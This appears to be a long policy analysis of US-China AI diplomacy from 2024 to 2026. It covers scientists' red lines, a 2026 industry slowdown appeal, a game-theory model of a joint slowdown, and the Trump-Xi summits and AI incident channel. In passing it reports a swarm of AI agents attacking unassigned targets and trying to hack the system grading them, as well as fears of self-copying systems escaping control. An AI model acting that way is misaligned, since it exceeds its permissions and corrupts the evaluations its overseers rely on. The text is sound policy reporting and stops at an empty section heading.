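The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from several countries. Leading participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The group first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, its members signed a statement with five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction,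 carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers and regulators about any of these abilities. In Venice that September, they called for international preparations for AI emergencies and for research into verification.

There is little evidence that these proposals reached the official talks. None of the five red lines appears in the Geneva readouts, and the nuclear rule came from existing American policy. The red lines resemble Chinese technical guidance on models that deceive people or copy themselves, but TC260, the Chinese standards committee, issued its 2024 requirements shortly before the scientists met in Beijing. The two documents may simply draw on the same research.

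Sometimes officials clearly influenced scholars, as when the Tsinghua scholars echoed the Foreign Ministry in their June 2026 collection. Sun also starts from the Lima agreement and suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule, then extending it to other strategic weapons.

The case for indirect influence is better. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) connects the new official dialogue to its authors' recent recommendations. But many experts had made similar recommendations, so this does not show that officials were following the authors' advice. Long acquaintance may still help officials know whom to call and what the other side means by a term. According to program notes from CISS, Chinese participants in a podcast discussed whether unofficial dialogue is "merely talking." Sullivan considers these dialogues valuable but thinks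 nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

### A narrow rule and a broad discussion

The Geneva talks and the Lima agreement suggest that governments which describe AI differently can agree on a specific act more easily than on a general account of risk. The Geneva talks covered the broad subject of "AI risk," so the United States could raise Chinese surveillance and China could raise American chip controls. The Lima agreement covered only one decision and who must make it, which left much less room for other disputes.

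However, narrow wording alone was not enough, since China had rejected a similar rule in Geneva. Biden and Xi also took up the question themselves, and neither had to give up anything valuable. Narrow wording can avoid an argument about what AI is, but one success under such easy conditions is weak evidence that it would work for a slowdown, which would require companies to give up speed and perhaps money.

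Some Chinese experts nevertheless prefer a limited agenda. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, wants the new official dialogue to stick to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and red lines in nuclear command. She warns against letting AI security become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. In November 2026 Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, AsiaOne reported.

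Some of the scientists' red lines have a similar form. Officials could agree that no AI system may copy itself without a person's approval, whatever they think about AGI or who is ahead. That promise would be harder to keep than the one about nuclear weapons, which presidents control, because private companies run most of the computers on which an AI system might copy itself.

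## The slowdown appeal of September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. On Monday, Trump rejected the idea, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman complained about "fear-mongering." Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington ten days later, so both governments had to respond to the framing of AI as a catastrophic risk at almost the same time.

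### What led up to it

Amodei had changed his mind about a slowdown during the year. In January he already called AI an existential risk, but he thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies eased off, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). In a separate warning about AI that improves itself, Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this an extremely complex form of arms control. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

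In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet call for one, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could still sign.

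The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents had made that request more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. In August, Vermont senator Sanders (2026), who wants Congress to pause advanced AI, wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg that new stories about their companies losing control of AI were appearing almost every day.

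On the evening of September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people in the company believed. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. This estimate is one person's judgment and nobody can check it, but it was harder to dismiss as a former employee's complaint because it came from a current employee whose job is to prevent that outcome.

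### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

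He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
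2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some of this would need government help, because competing companies cannot always coordinate legally.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible," taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

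Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators and asked governments to make other companies do the same. Puel notes that no lab had previously promised to act unilaterally, but calls the measures modest. They are modest because evaluators inside a lab don't slow it down, though they let other people check whether it is slowing down, which any later agreement on speed would require. Amodei's outline of the later steps gives no figure for how fast is too fast.

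The essay is much less conciliatory about China than about AI. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as was "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Shultz (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that, to protect that lead, Amodei wanted Washington to refuse China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on unauthorized distillation. In an interview with CBS the next day, Amodei said the two countries should at least agree not to use AI to make biological weapons.

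He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI." He probably meant to reassure Americans, but a Chinese official who already saw such proposals as an attempt to contain China could have quoted the sentence as proof.

### Who agreed, and how much it cost them

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also approved. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, had spoken against slowing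 down two days before the essay.

Posting agreement is easy, so what the companies did is more informative. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported on September 14 that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing development, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, covered Astra's release a day later, along with worries that its misbehavior would be harder to monitor. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That would be a large sacrifice if safety was the main reason, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

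### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

| Appeal | What would stop or slow | Until when | China's part |
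|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | At least six months | None specified, though "all key actors" should join |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None specified, but leading Chinese scientists signed |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow down | No date | Implied in "an international effort" |
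| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The rate at which frontier models improve | As long as safety work needs, within the American lead | Talks if possible, with chip controls kept in place |

No major lab paused in 2023. Musk signed the letter but announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later, so his support in 2026 deserves some caution. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable with regard to research, but a pause could also have given governments time to write rules.

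The 2025 statement matters for China mainly because Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed it. Yao is China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Both had also taken part in the scientists' dialogue that set a red line against AI improving itself without human approval, which is close to what worried Amodei in 2026. Influential people in China had therefore supported stopping a dangerous kind of AI development well before he wrote.

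The 2025 statement that Yao and Zhang signed, however, called for a ban on a particular kind of AI, not a limit on how fast AI improves. Such a limit could affect the model a Chinese company hopes to release next spring and preserve the gap between Chinese and American labs. A Chinese scientist could therefore support that statement and oppose Amodei's terms without contradiction.

### The replies in Washington

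Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also called Huang, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won’t stop our progress," Trump told the audience, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued on September 15 that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. These two claims are in tension, because the companies' leaders had just said that competition stopped them from slowing down alone and that they needed the government's help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, saying that labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important.

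Some commentators sided with Trump. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, approved of his line that whoever wins AI wins. But Leavy overlooks that under Amodei's plan, American companies would speed up again before China passed them. The objection that a slowdown would help China applies better to a plan without this limit.

The president's post did not settle American policy. In late November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had since advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also praised an incident hotline with China that came out of the September summit. The administration could evidently accept some of the practical measures while rejecting the idea of a slowdown.

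### The replies in China

Forlini reported that both presidents had rejected a slowdown, and cited the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun for the Chinese side. But Guo did not explicitly reject one in his remarks on September 14. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, gives a fuller version of them. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance, and asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI for good. He did not mention pace. "Fear-mongering" was probably aimed at people like Amodei, but "vicious competition" describes Trump's position at least as well.

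The experts the *Global Times* interviewed were blunter and did not see the American debate between slowing down and racing as a real one. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecommunications industry, said American officials wanted to preserve their country's dominance and American companies wanted to keep competitors from closing the gap. He predicted that none of the companies would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, from a research academy for trade, blamed an American habit of expecting others to do to America what America would do to them.

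These experts were right that Amodei, Bessent and Johnson all wanted the United States to stay ahead, but the article leaves out how they disagreed. Johnson opposed any moratorium, while Amodei wanted to use up some of the American lead on safety, which would let Chinese labs come closer. Containment also does not explain why Coxon would resign or why more than a thousand employees would ask for a way to slow their own employers. All three experts work on trade or telecommunications, so the article is a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers thought.

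Other observers of China gave similar explanations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power, and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. A University of Hong Kong professor called the letter self-serving and said it came just as the American lead was shrinking. By contrast, Paul Triolo thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but said the two countries still lacked basic agreement on what governments should do and which models to test.

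This kind of distrust predates Amodei's essay. In May an American columnist described telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Americans often cite Cold War arms control to show that rivals can cooperate, and Amodei himself, on CBS, compared the AI contest to the Cold War. But people in Beijing can read the same history as that of a country that coordinated with Washington and then collapsed.

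Support for slowing down is easier to find in Chinese technical work than in reactions to Amodei. The evidence includes the signatures of Yao and Zhang, and the red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which could restrict further work on a model that fails its tests. Even Xi, in his July speech, shared the essay's aim of having safeguards keep up with AI, though not by slowing AI down.

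### Doubts about the companies' motives

Many American critics agreed that the risks were serious but distrusted the source of the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was preparing to go public and expected to tell investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf concluded that outsiders should set the rules for companies in that position.

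Shultz liked the embedded evaluators and thought Congress should require them, though he expected companies to obstruct them. He objected most to what Amodei said about China, because he thought the head of a technology company had no business recommending foreign policy, especially policy that would anger the country whose help Washington most needed. He also thought distillation was a commercial problem, though Amodei had presented it as a danger to national security. Charles Mok, writing a few days after the essay, did not doubt that the executives were worried, but he thought they had replied so quickly that they almost seemed coordinated.

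A leading company can gain from a slowdown. If all companies improve at the same limited rate, their ranking stays roughly the same and the leader keeps its customers. It also avoids some of the cost of ever larger training runs. But the appeal could also hurt Anthropic, which would have to sell its shares to investors who had just heard its chief executive say that the product could cause a catastrophe and that progress should slow. The critics are right that the motive is mixed, which is a reason to judge the proposal by its terms and to have someone other than the companies enforce it.

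Other critics thought Amodei had not gone far enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) said in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence, he thought American companies should resume but go as slowly as they could without losing.

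### Must America race because China will not slow?

The most common reply to all these proposals was that China would not slow down, so the United States couldn't either. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. The argument depends on four claims: that China will keep going whatever the United States does, that it would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of developing AI at full speed, and that no agreement could change this.

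The evidence that China would refuse to slow down on any terms is weaker than people assume. Chinese officials have objected to pausing on American terms, but Washington has not offered any others. They seem most likely to reject permanent inferiority. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place for good, and recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. A threat might work, but it would also confirm for many people in Beijing that the United States is trying to contain China.

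A Chinese official could just as easily argue that China must race because the United States will not slow down. The evidence for that argument would be stronger, because Trump explicitly rejected guardrails, while Guo objected only to the way Americans were talking.

Whether China would overtake depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei's limit addresses this in principle, because American companies would never slow by more than their lead. But the lead may be too short for the extra year or two of safety work he hoped for. JPMorgan analysts, quoted by the *Global Times*, found that open-weight Chinese models released that summer were close to the American frontier. If the lead is only months, the limit, read strictly, would end the slowdown long before a year was up. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that international agreement is probably unavoidable.

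But Chinese labs might not keep up their present speed once nobody is ahead of them. They have fewer chips than American labs, and some have probably learned from American models through distillation. Repeating a result is usually easier than producing it first. These are reasons to think China would take longer to pass the United States than the gap suggests, though nobody knows how much longer.

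The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than developing AI at full speed has the least support. Amodei gave two reasons for fearing such a lead. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were preventing, and if the projects escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs strong defenses but asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model would still have to mine minerals, build factories and train soldiers to make and use drones, and China already has manufacturing advantages that do not depend on having the best model.

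Bauschard also noticed an inconsistency. Amodei fears that people may lose control of AI, but when he writes about China, he assumes that a Chinese system will do what the Chinese government wants. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and does not know which would happen. That is a fair answer, though people could lose control of American systems too.

Shultz objects that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China don't care about alignment. Xi's warning and the technical frameworks contradict the strongest version of that claim, but a weaker version is harder to dismiss because China's binding rules cover little beyond public chatbots. A huge American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from *Foreign Policy*'s research arm, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might attack American interests or move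 against Taiwan before it was too late.

The last claim, that no agreement is possible, depends mostly on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications in use. They make verification central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably find them. Research is harder to check. If AI systems can find better training methods on computers a lab already owns, a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't cover part of the progress that alarmed Amodei.

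His embedded evaluators would help with that, since they could see how a lab uses its computers. But a METR team at Anthropic would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted METR, and DeepSeek probably wouldn't let Americans work in its offices. Each country might have to appoint its own inspectors and let the other check a sample of their findings. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before, but rarely in private companies whose trade secrets are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

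Even if the first three claims were true, the argument would rule out only a long slowdown by the United States alone, not one short enough to preserve the American lead or one that both countries joined.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple game shows what an agreement would have to change. Suppose that each country decides whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each result is for the country making the choice:

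- Slowing down while the other races is worth 0.
- Racing while the other slows down is worth 3.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If both slow down, each gets V, which depends on the terms.

If the other country slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth pV on average, because a country that slows down gets V if the other joins and nothing if it doesn't. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if pV is greater than 2 + p. When V is above 1, this requires p to be greater than 2/(V − 1).

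If a joint slowdown is worth 4, a country should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, which is a lot of confidence to place in a rival. If the agreement freezes one country in second place, a joint slowdown might be worth only 1 to that country. That is less than it would get if both raced, and it should not slow down, no matter how likely the other is to do so. Goldstein and Salib warn about this case. The two countries may also value the same agreement differently, for example at 4 in Washington and 1 in Beijing.

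Inspections reduce both the gain from cheating and the harm to the other country. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating early enough for the other country to start racing again, and in those cases both countries end up with 2. Slowing down alone is then worth 1 on average instead of 0, and racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 3. If V is 4, slowing down is the better choice when p is above 40 percent. The table shows how high p must be at three values of V.

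| Value of a joint slowdown (V) | No inspections | Half of cheating caught early | All cheating caught early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, frozen in second place | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| 3, as good as winning the race alone | Never enough | More than 67% | Any chance |
| 4 | More than 67% | More than 40% | Any chance |

Inspections can therefore make a good agreement much easier to accept, but a country that would be worse off under an agreement than in a race needs better terms. China might want a ceiling that applies equally to both countries and lets Chinese labs catch up to it, or access to chips for hospitals and factories while the limit lasts. Amodei offered inspections, which were meant to raise p, but he wanted to keep the chip controls and the American lead, so his offer did little for China's V.

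Someone who thinks a race could well end in catastrophe would value "both race" at much less than 2. If it is worth only 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the necessary chance at V = 4 without inspections falls from two thirds to one third. With perfect inspections, even a country stuck in second place would prefer the agreement. This supports Smith's argument in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that Americans worried about AI need to make China "properly scared" as well. Evidence from a Chinese lab's own tests would probably be more convincing there than warnings from Americans who also want tighter chip controls.

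Among other simplifications, the example treats each country as one person making one decision. In fact, companies within each country are also competing, and the two governments would meet again and could punish each other later. If AI is likely to escape control, racing alone should also be worth much less than 3. The numbers are mainly useful for separating three questions that people in this debate tend to mix up: whether the other side will cheat, whether the deal is fair, and how dangerous the race is.

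### From the essay to Congress

Much of the American public was sympathetic to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. The poll question, as quoted there, did not mention China, so the results can't show how many people would still want to slow down if they expected China to continue. Many respondents may also have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

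In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei turned the appeal into an outline for legislation. He wanted companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," which would keep AI from entirely taking over the work of improving AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls. Lifland thought Amodei now relied too heavily on what the United States could do alone.

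By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement could delay a release but would not necessarily slow research, because a lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

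The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is closest to Amodei's idea. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A president who wanted no such limits might leave that power unused. The draft has one Republican backer, and Trump would have to sign it.

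Most of the law's measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei had warned in September that a rogue swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right about the timing, those measures would start too late to address the danger that prompted his essay. The delay would at least leave time to ask China for a matching limit before the American one took effect.

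## The three Trump-Xi summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over those six months, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials said the presidents had also agreed on unspecified guardrails and on keeping people involved in military decisions, but neither point appears in China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting. None of the three summits produced a limit on AI development, although American AI executives had called for a slowdown less than two weeks before the Washington summit.

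### Beijing: agreeing to talk

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about AI at his daily briefing and said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, Xinhua reported.

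Washington was the side that wanted to discuss AI's dangers in 2024, but the White House fact sheet left out the AI talks, most likely because of its audience. Trump's staff wrote it for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry," as its title says, and a promise to talk about AI offered those readers little. The White House was hardly hiding the talks, since Bessent spoke openly about them that month. Beijing had more to gain from announcing them. Guo called China and the United States "two leading AI powers," which presented China as an equal of the United States, whose officials often point out that China is behind.

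Outside experts did not expect much. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the promise of the new channels "uncertain." The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai was slightly more hopeful, writing that both governments still saw practical value in talking about AI even though their rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing power had not eased. The caution was reasonable, because a similar promise in 2023 had led to only one meeting, in Geneva.

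### New York: an alert system, but no chips

On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He said he wanted the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency," and described the proposal as a channel for communication, not a treaty.

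Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as the Geneva talks had. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has asked for talks on those controls more consistently than for anything else. China had now discussed AI twice without addressing the controls, so it evidently does not make them a condition for talks. This is little evidence of whether it would accept a demanding agreement that also left them out.

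The Americans may have wanted more than an alert system. Nikkei had reported earlier in the month that they planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This would have gone further because the laboratories could have shared weaknesses that had not yet caused an incident. Neither government mentioned such sharing in what it later published about their AI agreement.

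Chinese officials said less about the talks. Li called them "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which reprints the Xinhua report, puts AI in the headline but gives it only one sentence, at the end of an account of trade talks, and does not mention the alert proposal. Beijing may have wanted to save its answer for Xi's visit a few days later, when he could take credit for it.

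In New York, both sides sent the people who handle tariffs, whereas in Geneva American national security officials had met Chinese diplomats. The change had an advantage, because Bessent and He already met regularly and could reach their presidents quickly. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging one concession for another, and keeping chips out of the AI talks is harder when the same four people also discuss trade in the same building.

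### Washington: one text, two nouns

Xi's state visit lasted from September 23 to 25. The White House published the results in another *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last evening, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentences on AI from both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
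| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

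The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated a single text, after which each government put in its own word for the technology. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first. The American "by" November and the Chinese "in" November differ little, though a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

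Both governments used the phrase "risks and benefits" to describe what the new dialogue would cover. In 2024, American officials had wanted the Geneva talks to focus on risk and safety. Including benefits suits both China's development framing and Trump, who mostly talks about AI's promise. Three days after the visit ended, a Chinese official called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). An American attendee worried about loss of control could describe the purpose of the same meeting quite differently.

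The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence," Berkowitz reported, but Xinhua and the State Council both wrote "AI" that same day. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term and respects it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), which is not the same as adopting it. The White House claim was at best an overstatement, though Xi may have made a polite remark in private that the Americans took for agreement.

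The argument over the noun did no visible harm, because nothing in the text depended on what the word meant. Each government could use its preferred word in the version for its own public, and both versions included the same dialogue and channel. A limit on development would need an agreed definition, because inspectors would have to know which systems it covered.

### Why Trump renamed the technology

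Trump had introduced the new name at the United Nations days before Xi arrived. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence," and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The name was in a diplomatic text by September 25, four days before Trump signed the order requiring federal agencies to use it.

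Trump's reasons for the renaming were about image. The New World's *Trump officially renames AI 'super intelligence'... because it 'sounds much better'* (2026), a satirical column, quotes him calling the old term "a fake word." In the passage Giella quotes, the order uses more dignified language, describing today's systems as doing far more than imitating parts of human intelligence and as amplifying people's ingenuity. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trump was trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development."

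This does not show that Trump accepts the risk that researchers associate with superintelligence. Many researchers use the word to warn about future systems, while Trump uses it to praise products already on sale. During the September visit, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a reprinted news report, said that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity and that Xi was more measured on the subject.

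The new name could make warnings harder to express. When Senator Sanders asks Congress to ban superintelligence, he means systems beyond human ability. A voter who has seen federal websites apply "super intelligence" to mail-sorting software might think Sanders wants to ban that software too. But the word "super" could also alarm people who were indifferent to "artificial intelligence". There is no good evidence yet of either effect.

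Stanciuc reports that six technology executives also signed the order's last page, including Dario Amodei, who had warned of catastrophe about two weeks earlier. His signature obviously did not mean that he had stopped worrying, so endorsing the term is poor evidence of anyone's beliefs. On December 4, Giella reported, Trump praised the new name again but added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. He said this in passing, perhaps as a joke, but it was more than he had conceded in September.

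### What would set off an alert

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each government would tell the other. Bessent's proposal in New York had a rough threshold, since it covered national security events, but the published sentences have none. Under the administration's own definition, a literal reading of "SI incident" could include even a minor error, such as a chatbot giving incorrect tax advice.

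The sentences also name no office that would send or receive an alert. This matters because the officials who negotiated the channel would not be the first to hear of an accident. In the United States, a company would probably notice first and have to decide whether to call the government. An agency would then have to judge how serious the incident was, and an official with authority would have to approve a message to Beijing. A system that copies itself across the internet could do a lot of damage before that message was sent.

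In the summer's hacking incident, OpenAI took days to trace the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own testing. Until then, Washington could not have told Beijing that a runaway American system was involved, even with a perfect hotline. An alert system therefore depends on how well companies monitor their own models and on whether the law makes them report what they find.

Governments also have reasons to stay silent. An honest alert would reveal information a rival could use, including that one of the country's laboratories had lost control of a system, what the system could do, and perhaps which computers it had got into. Chinese officials might worry that Washington would cite an alert to justify tighter chip controls, and American officials might be wary of giving Beijing a description of their best model's abilities.

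The channel would be most useful when one country could mistake an AI accident for an attack. Suppose that AI agents escape from an American laboratory and begin breaking into Chinese power companies. To Beijing, this would look like an American cyberattack. Washington could prevent retaliation by quickly telling Beijing that the agents were American, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and how to stop it. Washington would want the same message if the agents were Chinese and the targets American. Both governments can see the use of such a message without believing in superintelligence or changing their views of who should lead.

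The history of nuclear hotlines gives reason for both patience and doubt about the AI channel. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but agreed only in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The AI channel likewise exists without an agreement on what to report. Lines between Washington and Beijing have also failed because one side declined to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China turned down the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs.

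The two governments seem aware of that wider problem. They agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The AI channel could also help, provided that officials settle who answers it and practice using it.

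### Shenzhen: guardrails without a definition

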